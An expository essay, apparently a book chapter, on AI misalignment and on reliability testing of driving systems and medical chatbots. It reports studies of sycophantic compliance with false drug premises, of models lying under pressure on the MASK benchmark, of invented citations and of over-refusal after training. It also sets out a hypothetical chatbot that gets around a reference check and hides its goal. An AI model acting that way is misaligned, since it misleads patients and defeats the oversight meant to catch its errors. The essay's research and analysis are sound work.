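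In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla listed seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have turned the function on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be good enough, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

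Nothing had malfunctioned, and Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. The company described the function's design in the field for the cause of the defect. It agreed to switch the function off after two meetings with the regulator.

Tesla designed the car to make rolling stops, so the behaviour was neither an error nor a wrong goal, both of which are unintended. Whether it was misaligned depends on whose intentions count. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as behaviour that violates the values of stakeholders or society, even when the user means well. A pedestrian at the junction is a stakeholder who never chose the setting. By that definition, the car was aligned with Tesla and the driver but misaligned with the people around it.

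A designer could reply that good driving sometimes means breaking a rule. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and spent a day a week at Waymo for six years, gives the example of crossing double lines. This is technically illegal in California, but a car sometimes ought to do it, and Dragan (2024) describes how hard it is to define when in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. The designer's defence is weaker for a rolling stop, which saves only a moment. A full stop also gives the software more time to detect a cyclist it missed at first.

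More pictures of stop signs would not have fixed the problem, because the cars already recognised the signs. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same beta system, and Fortune (2023) reported that the faults again included incomplete stops, along with driving straight on from turn-only lanes. Nobody would deliberately design a car to drive straight on from a turn-only lane, so the later incomplete stops may also have been errors. Software that learns by copying people could also pick up rolling stops from human drivers without any engineer programming them.

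### When copying a driver teaches the wrong cue

In imitation learning, a network learns from recordings of an expert, such as a driver, to predict the expert's next action. Training rewards it for matching what the expert did, whatever the reason.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The light comes on one picture after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one picture after the driver releases it. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on will disagree with the driver in only two pictures out of 600, so it scores 99.7%. On the road, however, the light comes on only if the car brakes, and the car brakes only if the light is on. The car never starts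 braking.

A network trained without a view of the dashboard has to rely on another cue, such as the pedestrian in front of the car, and drives better despite having less information. To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the network's input in several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it hadn't been trained on, but worse at playing.

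They also cite another team's experiment in a realistic driving simulation. A network given the car's past path predicted human driving better than one without it, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation).

To fix this, the researchers worked out which inputs really cause the expert's actions. With 20 inputs there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of causes, so they trained a single network with randomly chosen inputs switched off. They then let versions using different inputs act, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the versions disagreed. These trials separated the light from the braking, which more recordings of ordinary driving would not have done.

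### The car's own motion as a cue

Newer driving models have similar problems. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner that had to wait for oncoming traffic before passing an obstacle. In four simulated scenarios, the researchers turned the car by hand while oncoming traffic still blocked the way. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planner's target speed jumped to normal driving speed. An expert driver turns out of the lane only once the road is clear, so the planner had apparently learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear.

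A planner can also rely too heavily on the car's speed. When Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, set the speed reading of a planner called VAD-tiny to zero, its average error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. Part of that increase is reasonable, since any planner should plan a shorter path when its speed reading is zero. In the same test, the average error of their own version, which they trained to rely less on misleading cues, rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres.

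The method draws on a formula from the mathematics of cause and effect:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, z) × P(z)

Here S is a cue, Y is the car's response, and z is the context. Suppose a planner slows for a braking car 95% of the time at junctions and 60% of the time elsewhere. If 90% of the braking cars in its training data are at junctions, it seems to respond to 91.5% of them. But if junctions make up 20% of driving, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.8, or 67%. Much of the apparent response to braking cars was a response to junctions. Tang and colleagues approximate this correction by grouping scenes into typical contexts and removing the part of each internal signal that the context predicts.

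A model can also detect a hazard but hardly use that information when planning. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, an Nvidia driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The planned paths ran into the obstacle 58.1% of the time, even though a simple probe could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned speed and distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

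The written reasoning had little effect on the planned distance either. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

Cercola and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of an unsafe plan. The model may not register the hazard, it may be unable to produce a safe path, or the hazard may register but have too little influence on the path. To test whether the model could brake, they gave it the obstacle's exact position and penalised paths that went beyond a safe stopping point, without retraining it. Collisions with the obstacle in the planned paths fell to 14.5%. All the remaining collisions involved obstacles eight metres away, and in some of those cases there was no room to stop. In a separate simulation where the car had to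 brake for a stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 in 24 runs to none.

These results complicate the knowledge test because the model contained information about the obstacle and a safe path was possible. Under Shah, Varma and colleagues' definition, one could say that the model behaved as though its goal were to keep to its recent speed. But the researchers had supplied the obstacle's position themselves. When they instead used a separately trained program to estimate the position from the model's internal activity, collisions at new sites fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. That is better evidence that the model had the information it needed, though every hazard was simulated.

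Saying that the car keeps to its recent speed helps predict its behavior, but calling this a goal adds little, because the car does not steer around other things in order to hit the obstacle. In this case, how to fix the error matters more than what to call it. The model already detects obstacles, so training it on more pictures of them may not help. Training it on scenes where keeping to its recent speed would be a mistake might help, but such scenes are rare in recordings because human drivers usually avoid getting into them.

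Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, found weak responses to pedestrians in all six driving models they tested. They erased a pedestrian from real street images and compared each model's plans with and without the pedestrian. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian went. The pedestrian's presence shifted the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

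The figure probably overstates the danger on real roads, because each plan covered only 2.5 seconds and the car could not react again. The researchers also assigned a speed to many images taken from stationary cars, so a model could receive conflicting evidence about whether the car was moving.

Making a model explain itself does not reliably correct these errors. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained models to write down what would have prevented an accident before choosing to stop, slow down or keep going. The models generally became more cautious. One got 45.7% of the "stop" cases right at the first attempt, up from 21.7%, but its score on the "keep going" cases fell from 59.3% to 45.1%. Hiding the object that had caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people changed their decisions only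 when the cause was hidden.

### Helpful answers to impossible drug questions

Acetaminophen is the generic name of the drug in Tylenol, so if a user asks for an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, the only truthful answer is that they are the same drug. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 50 requests of this kind. The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, all since overtaken by newer models.

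GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and the smaller of the two Llama models complied with 47. The larger Llama model did best but refused only 21. Earlier work by the same team had shown that all five could match these brand and generic names almost perfectly.

The researchers then told the models that they were allowed to refuse. This added no medical knowledge, but GPT-4o refused 31 requests and GPT-4 refused 32. When the prompt also reminded the models to recall the facts about the drugs, each refused 47 and correctly explained why.

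Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of illogical requests about other drugs, each with a clear refusal. When then given 100 new requests about cancer drugs, the model refused all 100, up from 12 before the training, and gave the right reason in 79. The effect also carried over to requests based on false distinctions between writers and their pen names. This experiment resembles the earlier test for telling ignorance from a tendency, and its result suggests that the model had the relevant facts but its earlier training had taught it to comply anyway.

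Some of the improvement may have come from the models refusing more requests in general. After the training, GPT-4o-mini answered only 15 of 20 sensible requests, and the smaller Llama model answered 12. A chatbot that refuses a quarter or more of sensible questions would frustrate most patients, though Chen and colleagues consider these results a successful balance. The true rates are uncertain because the test included only 20 such requests.

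Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It probably comes from post-training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that assuming the user is right is an easy way for a model to seem helpful. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites a study that found sycophancy in five commercial assistants, which suggests the cause is how developers train them rather than a fault in any one product. The paper gives the example of a patient who fears having caught HIV from a door handle. A sycophantic chatbot may list unlikely ways this could have happened, whereas a therapist would help the patient discover that the fear is unfounded.

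Raters can only reward what they notice. In an experiment Dragan describes, training on human ratings made a model look better to the raters while its real performance got worse. The researchers could tell because they knew how good each answer really was.

The term "misalignment" fits the drug answers better than Tesla's rolling stops, because Tesla intended its cars to roll through stop signs. No developer intended a chatbot to invent differences between two names for the same drug. The developers wanted helpful answers, but the behavior they rewarded was only partly the same as being helpful.

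### Separating honesty from accuracy

A single wrong answer can't show whether a model had the facts, so a tester needs at least two answers. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test around this idea in *The MASK Benchmark*. They argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) instead of honesty (whether its statements match those beliefs).

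"Belief" here means what the model states when nothing pushes it towards another answer. MASK first asks for the fact neutrally, then pressures the model to say something false, and compares the two answers. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK has more than 1,500 examples in six categories. Some ask for made-up statistics, and others check whether a model will stand by an earlier falsehood.

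Suppose the right dose of a drug is 60 mg. An invented set of answers shows how the two measures separate:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg | 60 mg | Yes | Yes |
| 60 mg | 120 mg | Yes | No |
| 90 mg | 90 mg | No | Yes |
| 90 mg | 60 mg | No | No |

In the third row, the model could harm a patient even though it is honest by this definition. In the last row, it gives the right dose but is dishonest because it contradicts its own neutral answer.

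Larger models were more accurate on the MASK benchmark but no more honest, and many leading models of the time readily lied under pressure. We therefore can't expect greater knowledge to prevent every false statement. Ren and colleagues improved honesty with fairly simple changes to the models' internal activity.

MASK depends on getting a stable neutral answer, one the model gives without pressure. Dragan describes a model that answered a moral question with "no" when it had to explain itself and "yes" when it didn't. If a model's neutral answers change this easily, a contradiction under pressure is weak evidence of dishonesty. Some MASK situations also include an instruction to mislead the user, so a model that lies may be obeying whoever wrote the instruction. The model is dishonest either way, but whether it is misaligned depends again on whose intentions it is supposed to follow.

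### Is hallucination a form of misalignment?

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats hallucinations as ordinary errors. A model that accidentally gives false information has failed at reliability, however serious the harm. CSIS distinguishes such a model from one that conceals information or exploits a loophole to advance an objective.

Good arguments support this view. A model that invents a dose usually gains nothing by it and does nothing more to make the patient take it. Pretraining alone can produce such errors, before anyone has rewarded the model for sounding confident. Every behaviour of a trained network has some cause in its training, so if such a cause were enough to make an error misalignment, every mistake would be misalignment. A reader raised this objection to the blogger Ozy Brennan, who takes the opposite view, and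 asked why ordinary buggy code wouldn't count as misaligned too.

Brennan's *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* starts with the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may have aimed badly. Alternatively, it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore them, and the child was wearing a hat. Better aim would make the drone safer in the first case but more dangerous in the second.

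Brennan groups hallucination with the second drone because language models can write "I don't know", and can often tell when they are uncertain, but training rewarded them for guessing. Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading supports the last point. On Brennan's view, it is enough to show that a model reliably does something its developers didn't intend, although it could have done what they intended. Nobody has to show that the model wants to deceive anyone.

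Brennan also claims that activity patterns related to lying appear when models hallucinate. If this were generally true, it would be strong evidence for misalignment. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model came to attribute an invented paper to Karpathy, the familiar name seemed to have suppressed the model's usual refusal, which looks more like a false positive than a lie.

CSIS and Brennan disagree less than it first appears. CSIS also defines misalignment as any departure from what developers or users intended, which would include hallucinations, and it blames training rewards for models' tendency to answer confidently when they lack the answer. The two disagree over whether a model must pursue a goal to be misaligned, or whether it is enough that training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

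### One invented citation

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot for a clinical trial that supports a certain dose of a rare drug. The chatbot gives a title, two authors, a journal and a year, but no such trial exists.

In one version of the case, the model gives the same title on every attempt and rates its confidence at 95%, and no probe can distinguish its internal activity from that behind a real citation. CSIS's label fits this version because the model lacks the fact and has no sign of the gap on which to base an "I don't know." Brennan could still answer that training might have weakened the warning signs, and GPT-4 did become less well calibrated during post-training.

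In another version, the model gives ten different titles in ten attempts. When the pharmacist asks in a new conversation whether the first trial exists, the model replies that the trial probably doesn't. The model could have warned the pharmacist, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the original answer. If the model consistently denies that the trial exists, that answer was also dishonest by MASK's standard.

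Even then, the uncertainty may not have influenced the answer, just as the obstacle had little influence on Alpamayo's path. A developer could check by telling the model that a false citation is much worse than none. If the model then declines more often for invented trials than for real ones, the signs of uncertainty can affect its answers, and the original instructions or training gave them too little weight.

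The same repair should have different results depending on which of the two labels fits. Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000 requests for citations, knows a real trial for 700 of them and invents one for the other 300. A search tool that finds real trials for 200 of those 300 cuts the inventions to 100. That may be all a developer can do at first if the problem was only missing knowledge, but if the problem was the reward for guessing, the chatbot will still invent a trial whenever the search finds nothing.

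Now suppose the developer adds no knowledge but rewards the chatbot for declining when it is unsure, and it then declines 275 requests. If it can tell fairly well when it is unsure, it might decline 240 of the 300 requests it can't answer and only 35 of the 700 it can, leaving 60 invented citations. If it can't tell at all, it will decline at random, refusing about 27.5% of each group. About 218 invented citations then remain, and the pharmacist loses about 193 real ones. The number of refusals is the same in both cases, so counting them alone would not reveal the difference.

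A fair experiment would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same facts. The training would score a false citation below "I don't know" for the first copy and equal to it for the second. Researchers would then test both on subjects that this extra training hadn't covered. If the first copy mostly declined to answer where the second invented something, the reward would be the main cause of the false citations. If the first copy's refusals were scattered at random, the better explanation would be that the model can't detect the limits of its knowledge.

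The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Kalai and colleagues found that stated penalties made the models they tested abstain more but left them overconfident, so the models' signs of uncertainty were usable but poor. Chen and colleagues changed their models' behaviour without teaching them new drug facts, but they studied compliance with false requests, not invented citations.

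Neither result shows a model pursuing false citations as an aim. Researchers could test for that by telling a chatbot that a librarian will look up every reference. A model with no internal signal of its own uncertainty would keep inventing trials, and one that had only learned to guess might decline more often. But if the chatbot began citing unpublished reports and out-of-print books that the librarian couldn't easily find, it would be getting around the check. Dragan warns that a system has a reason to hide what it is doing if it pursues a goal while registering that people don't want that goal pursued. More medical knowledge would make the false citations of such a chatbot harder to catch.

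## What testing can show, in cars and in medical chatbots

A developer who has retrained a chatbot to stop inventing doses still has to show that wrong doses have become rare. The obvious test is to ask it many questions and count the mistakes, but even a perfect score proves less than most people would expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a fraction p of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

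(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the system would have had less than one chance in 20 of passing every trial.

A chatbot that answers 1,000 dose questions correctly could therefore still get 0.3% of dose questions in general wrong. If parents ask it a million a month, it could give 3,000 wrong doses a month. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need 3 million correct answers in a row, and someone would have to check them all. A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

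The questions also have to be independent. Suppose the test contains 50 questions about each of 20 drugs, and the model gets either all or none of the questions about each drug right. The test is then closer to 20 trials than 1,000, and the model could be wrong about roughly 14% of drugs. If the examiners overlook one wrong dose in ten, the bound for 1,000 independent questions also rises, from 0.3% to 0.33%.

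In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need

2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

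without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes even more driving. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths at the same rate, and a car that is 20% safer would cause about 44. Chance typically moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so 5 billion miles is only just enough to tell the two apart.

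Fleets have grown much larger since 2016. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in 16 or 17 months. But the company changes its software many times in that time, and miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

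### Getting by with fewer miles

Most miles are uneventful, so engineers try to skip them. Suppose a car meets a lane closure once every 1,000 miles, and the company wants to show that closures cause less than one failure per million miles. On the road, the car would need to drive 3 million miles without such a failure, meeting about 3,000 closures. Engineers can instead set up 3,000 closures on a test track or in a simulator and leave out the driving in between. This scenario testing gives the same bound with about a thousandth of the driving, but only if the company has correctly estimated how often closures occur. If cars meet one every 100 miles, the same failure-free test shows only that closures cause less than ten failures per million miles.

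Simulation lets engineers replay a recorded drive and change one thing at a time, such as the speed of a pedestrian or the height of the sun. They can also run scenes too dangerous to stage. But a simulator can leave out situations that the people who wrote it didn't expect. If the engineers in the Tempe case, who expected pedestrians only at crosswalks, had also written the simulated pedestrians, no number of runs would have produced a woman crossing elsewhere.

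Hardware engineers have long shortened tests by making conditions worse, for example by running a part hot until it breaks. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by increasing the load, corrupting the inputs or making the surroundings harsher. For a dosing chatbot, this could mean asking questions with misspelled drug names, weights in pounds, or a child's age that doesn't fit the weight. If the chatbot fails on 20% of these questions, the developer has found faults to fix but hasn't measured the failure rate in use. To estimate that rate, the developer also has to know how often parents ask such questions.

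Companies can also release new software to a few cars first. If 50 cars each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 52,500 miles in a week. A week without failures then puts the bound at one failure per 17,500 miles. A staged release therefore catches common faults before they reach the whole fleet but will usually miss a fault that appears once in a million miles.

All these methods work best on hazards someone has already thought of. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera or a driving rule doesn't suit the road. It sorts situations by whether the developers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. Engineers then redesign the system to handle the known hazards or keep it away from them. They also search for unknown hazards by driving in varied places, combining conditions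 at random in simulation and studying near misses.

Nobody can count the undiscovered hazards, but Turing's method for estimating unseen facts can also estimate how often a fleet will meet new kinds of events. Suppose a fleet logs 5,000 odd events, and 50 of them are the only one of their kind in the log. About 1% of future odd events should then be of a kind the fleet has never met. With one odd event every 100 miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would initially meet about 400 of these new events a week. Most would be harmless, and the number depends heavily on how finely the engineers divide events into kinds.

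### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Waymo describes its own as a formal explanation of how it decides that its cars can drive without a human, including the evidence that no unreasonable risk remains.

For example, a company might claim that its cars don't endanger children getting on or off a school bus. That claim could rest on three smaller ones: the car recognises the bus and its flashing lights, it stops, and it stays stopped until the lights go off. Each needs its own tests. A reviewer can then challenge a single step, which is impossible if the company reports only total miles driven. But the company writes the argument and picks the evidence, and a reviewer can easily overlook a step that the company forgot.

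Pan and colleagues propose a similar document for the reliability of AI systems. It would state the operating conditions, the measurements, the test results and the changes that make new tests necessary. They stress that evidence is no longer valid when a developer changes the model, the documents it draws on or the tools it uses. A chatbot that looks up doses in a database therefore needs new dose tests when the database changes, even if the model stays the same.

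No developer can have pharmacists check 3 million answers after every weekly update, so the developer has to argue that most of the old evidence is still valid. But Waymo's trouble with school buses began with an update to a part of the software that had no obvious connection to school buses.

### Waymo's crash record

After release, a company can compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's own analysis counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The benchmark for human drivers comes from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, and it gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and the company lets others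 download the data.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 crash reports that self-driving car operators had to file with NHTSA. Excluding duplicates and events such as a parking gate touching a car left 736 incidents. For each, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the door. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026), and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates.

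| Type of crash | Analysis by | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |

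The intervals in the last column are rough calculations based on the number of Waymo crashes, and they treat the human rates as exact. Waymo's figures imply very few of the worst crashes, with about three causing a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts.

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in these crashes in Atlanta, but this is weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers there. They had no such crash in 8.6 million miles, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on their crash rate at 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers with the average local crash rate would have about a 15% chance of driving the same distance without such a crash.

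The data also cannot yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Clubic notes that the company has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo's miles come from many versions of the software.

### Objections to the comparison

Some critics argue that the human benchmark is too easy because it includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the view that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but a sober, attentive person with a new car learns less from it.

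Emergency braking probably explains only part of the difference. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where ordinary emergency braking works less well than it does for a car straight ahead. The reduction for rear-end crashes is only 48%. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They also found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, though better software has a limited ability to prevent these crashes when the other driver isn't looking.

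The correction for unreported crashes is another possible weakness. Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to an estimate NHTSA uses, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, that rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo has to report even very minor contact. In 41% of its reported crashes with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

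The number of people in the cars could also bias the injury figures. A robotaxi has no driver to injure and is often empty between trips, so the same collision would injure someone less often in a Waymo car than in an ordinary one. This bias doesn't affect the count of airbags that opened, which shows a similar reduction, and it matters less for the IIHS measure.

That measure has its own weakness, because it depends on judgement. But the researchers would have had to miss more than two-thirds of the reportable crashes for Waymo's true rate to equal the human one. They also relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the crash descriptions. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

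The results vary by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin, but they cover later years and leave out crashes without injuries.

Together, the two analyses are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver does on city streets. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts this "on a limited scale". Neither analysis covers freeways, so neither bears on the incidents in which Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones.

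### How a good average hides a repeated failure

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, according to Infobae. A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still keep making one particular mistake.

Suppose Waymo's cars illegally pass 20 stopped school buses in the 50 million miles they drive in a quarter, or 0.4 per million miles. If each pass injured a child, the injury-crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 1.07 per million miles. That is still less than a third of the human benchmark, but nobody would accept such a fleet. If none of the passes led to a collision, the published crash rates wouldn't change.

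Waymo has had this sort of problem before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes how cars running an earlier version of the software hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Nobody was hurt, so these collisions don't appear in the injury statistics.

To find such faults, a regulator needs a failure rate for each situation. For school buses, that means dividing the number of illegal passes by the number of stopped buses the cars meet. If the cars met 2,000 stopped buses in 50 million miles and illegally passed 20 of them, they failed at one bus in a hundred, even though 20 failures look negligible beside the total mileage.

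### The school-bus repair

The school-bus fault came from a feature that Waymo designed to move its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature caused no known trouble until a software version of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could drive off while the red lights were still flashing.

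In terms of the safety case above, the car recognised the bus and stopped, but it didn't stay stopped. Earlier tests of the courtesy feature were of little use once the predictions feeding it changed. If the fault appeared during the new version's initial, smaller release, nobody noticed it. Waymo installed that version across most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September.

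NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus. The fleet had already driven 100 million miles and was adding 2 million every week, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been other such incidents, as NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports. The Austin school district had documented 19, including one in which a student was still in the road.

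Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, tested a fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. By then, the repair was already in doubt. A spokesman for the Austin school district told CBS News that a twentieth citation came after Waymo announced it had fixed the problem (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*).

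The rule of three helps estimate how long a retest should last. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, or about one every four days. If the fix had done nothing, Waymo should have expected three more within 13 days, so 13 school-term days without a citation would have been fair evidence of some improvement. To show a 90% reduction, Waymo would have needed about 125 days without one.

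On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

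An observer on the pavement would have seen the same failure as in September, but this time the car waited and a person gave it the wrong answer. Engineers could have tested the November fix on thousands of simulated buses without finding this problem, unless the simulation included the remote staff and their mistakes.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the repair had worked. In its summary, NHTSA reported that "a majority of the incidents" it identified "occurred after the November 17, 2025 remedy date." The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

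This is damaging for Waymo. It shows that the November update didn't end the problem, but not that the fix made no difference. The faulty version was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. To use invented numbers, if there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 17, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 1.8. Publicity may also have led schools to report more incidents.

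Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Even excluding the summer holidays, that period is roughly long enough to suggest a 90% reduction in citations compared with autumn 2025. But a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, and NHTSA is counting incidents.

### Testing language models for more than accuracy

An average can hide just as much about a language model. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The models acted as agents, using tools and taking several steps to complete a task. The researchers borrowed their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided it into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

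Consistency concerns whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by that maximum and subtract the result from 1:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.8², or 0.64. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, because nobody can predict what it will do next. An agent that always fails scores (−1)², or 1, since it is perfectly consistent.

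It is useful to measure consistency separately from accuracy, even though the last result looks absurd. Suppose two chatbots each answer half of all dose questions correctly. One always gets adult doses right and children's doses wrong, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other has an even chance of being right on every question, so it scores 0. A hospital could use the first for adults only, but it would have to check every answer from the second.

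The score needs many repetitions of each question. With only five attempts per question, the chatbot that guesses can't get exactly half its attempts right, and its average score is 0.2 instead of 0.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The changes include tools that fail, data in a different format and instructions in different words. If a chatbot gets 90% of dose questions right in the test's wording but 72% when parents ask them in their own words, its robustness is 0.8.

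Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. A chatbot that claims 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but a pharmacist couldn't tell from its confidence which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Their main predictability score, based on the Brier score, combines both measures.

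Safety here means that failures do limited damage. A language model checks each task for rule violations, such as deleting data without permission, and rates their severity. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that causes harm a quarter as severe in 4% of tasks. Because an average like this can hide a rare disaster, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score.

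That overall score, the average of the other three dimensions, barely rose over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Models from all the leading developers had similar scores, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to one company.

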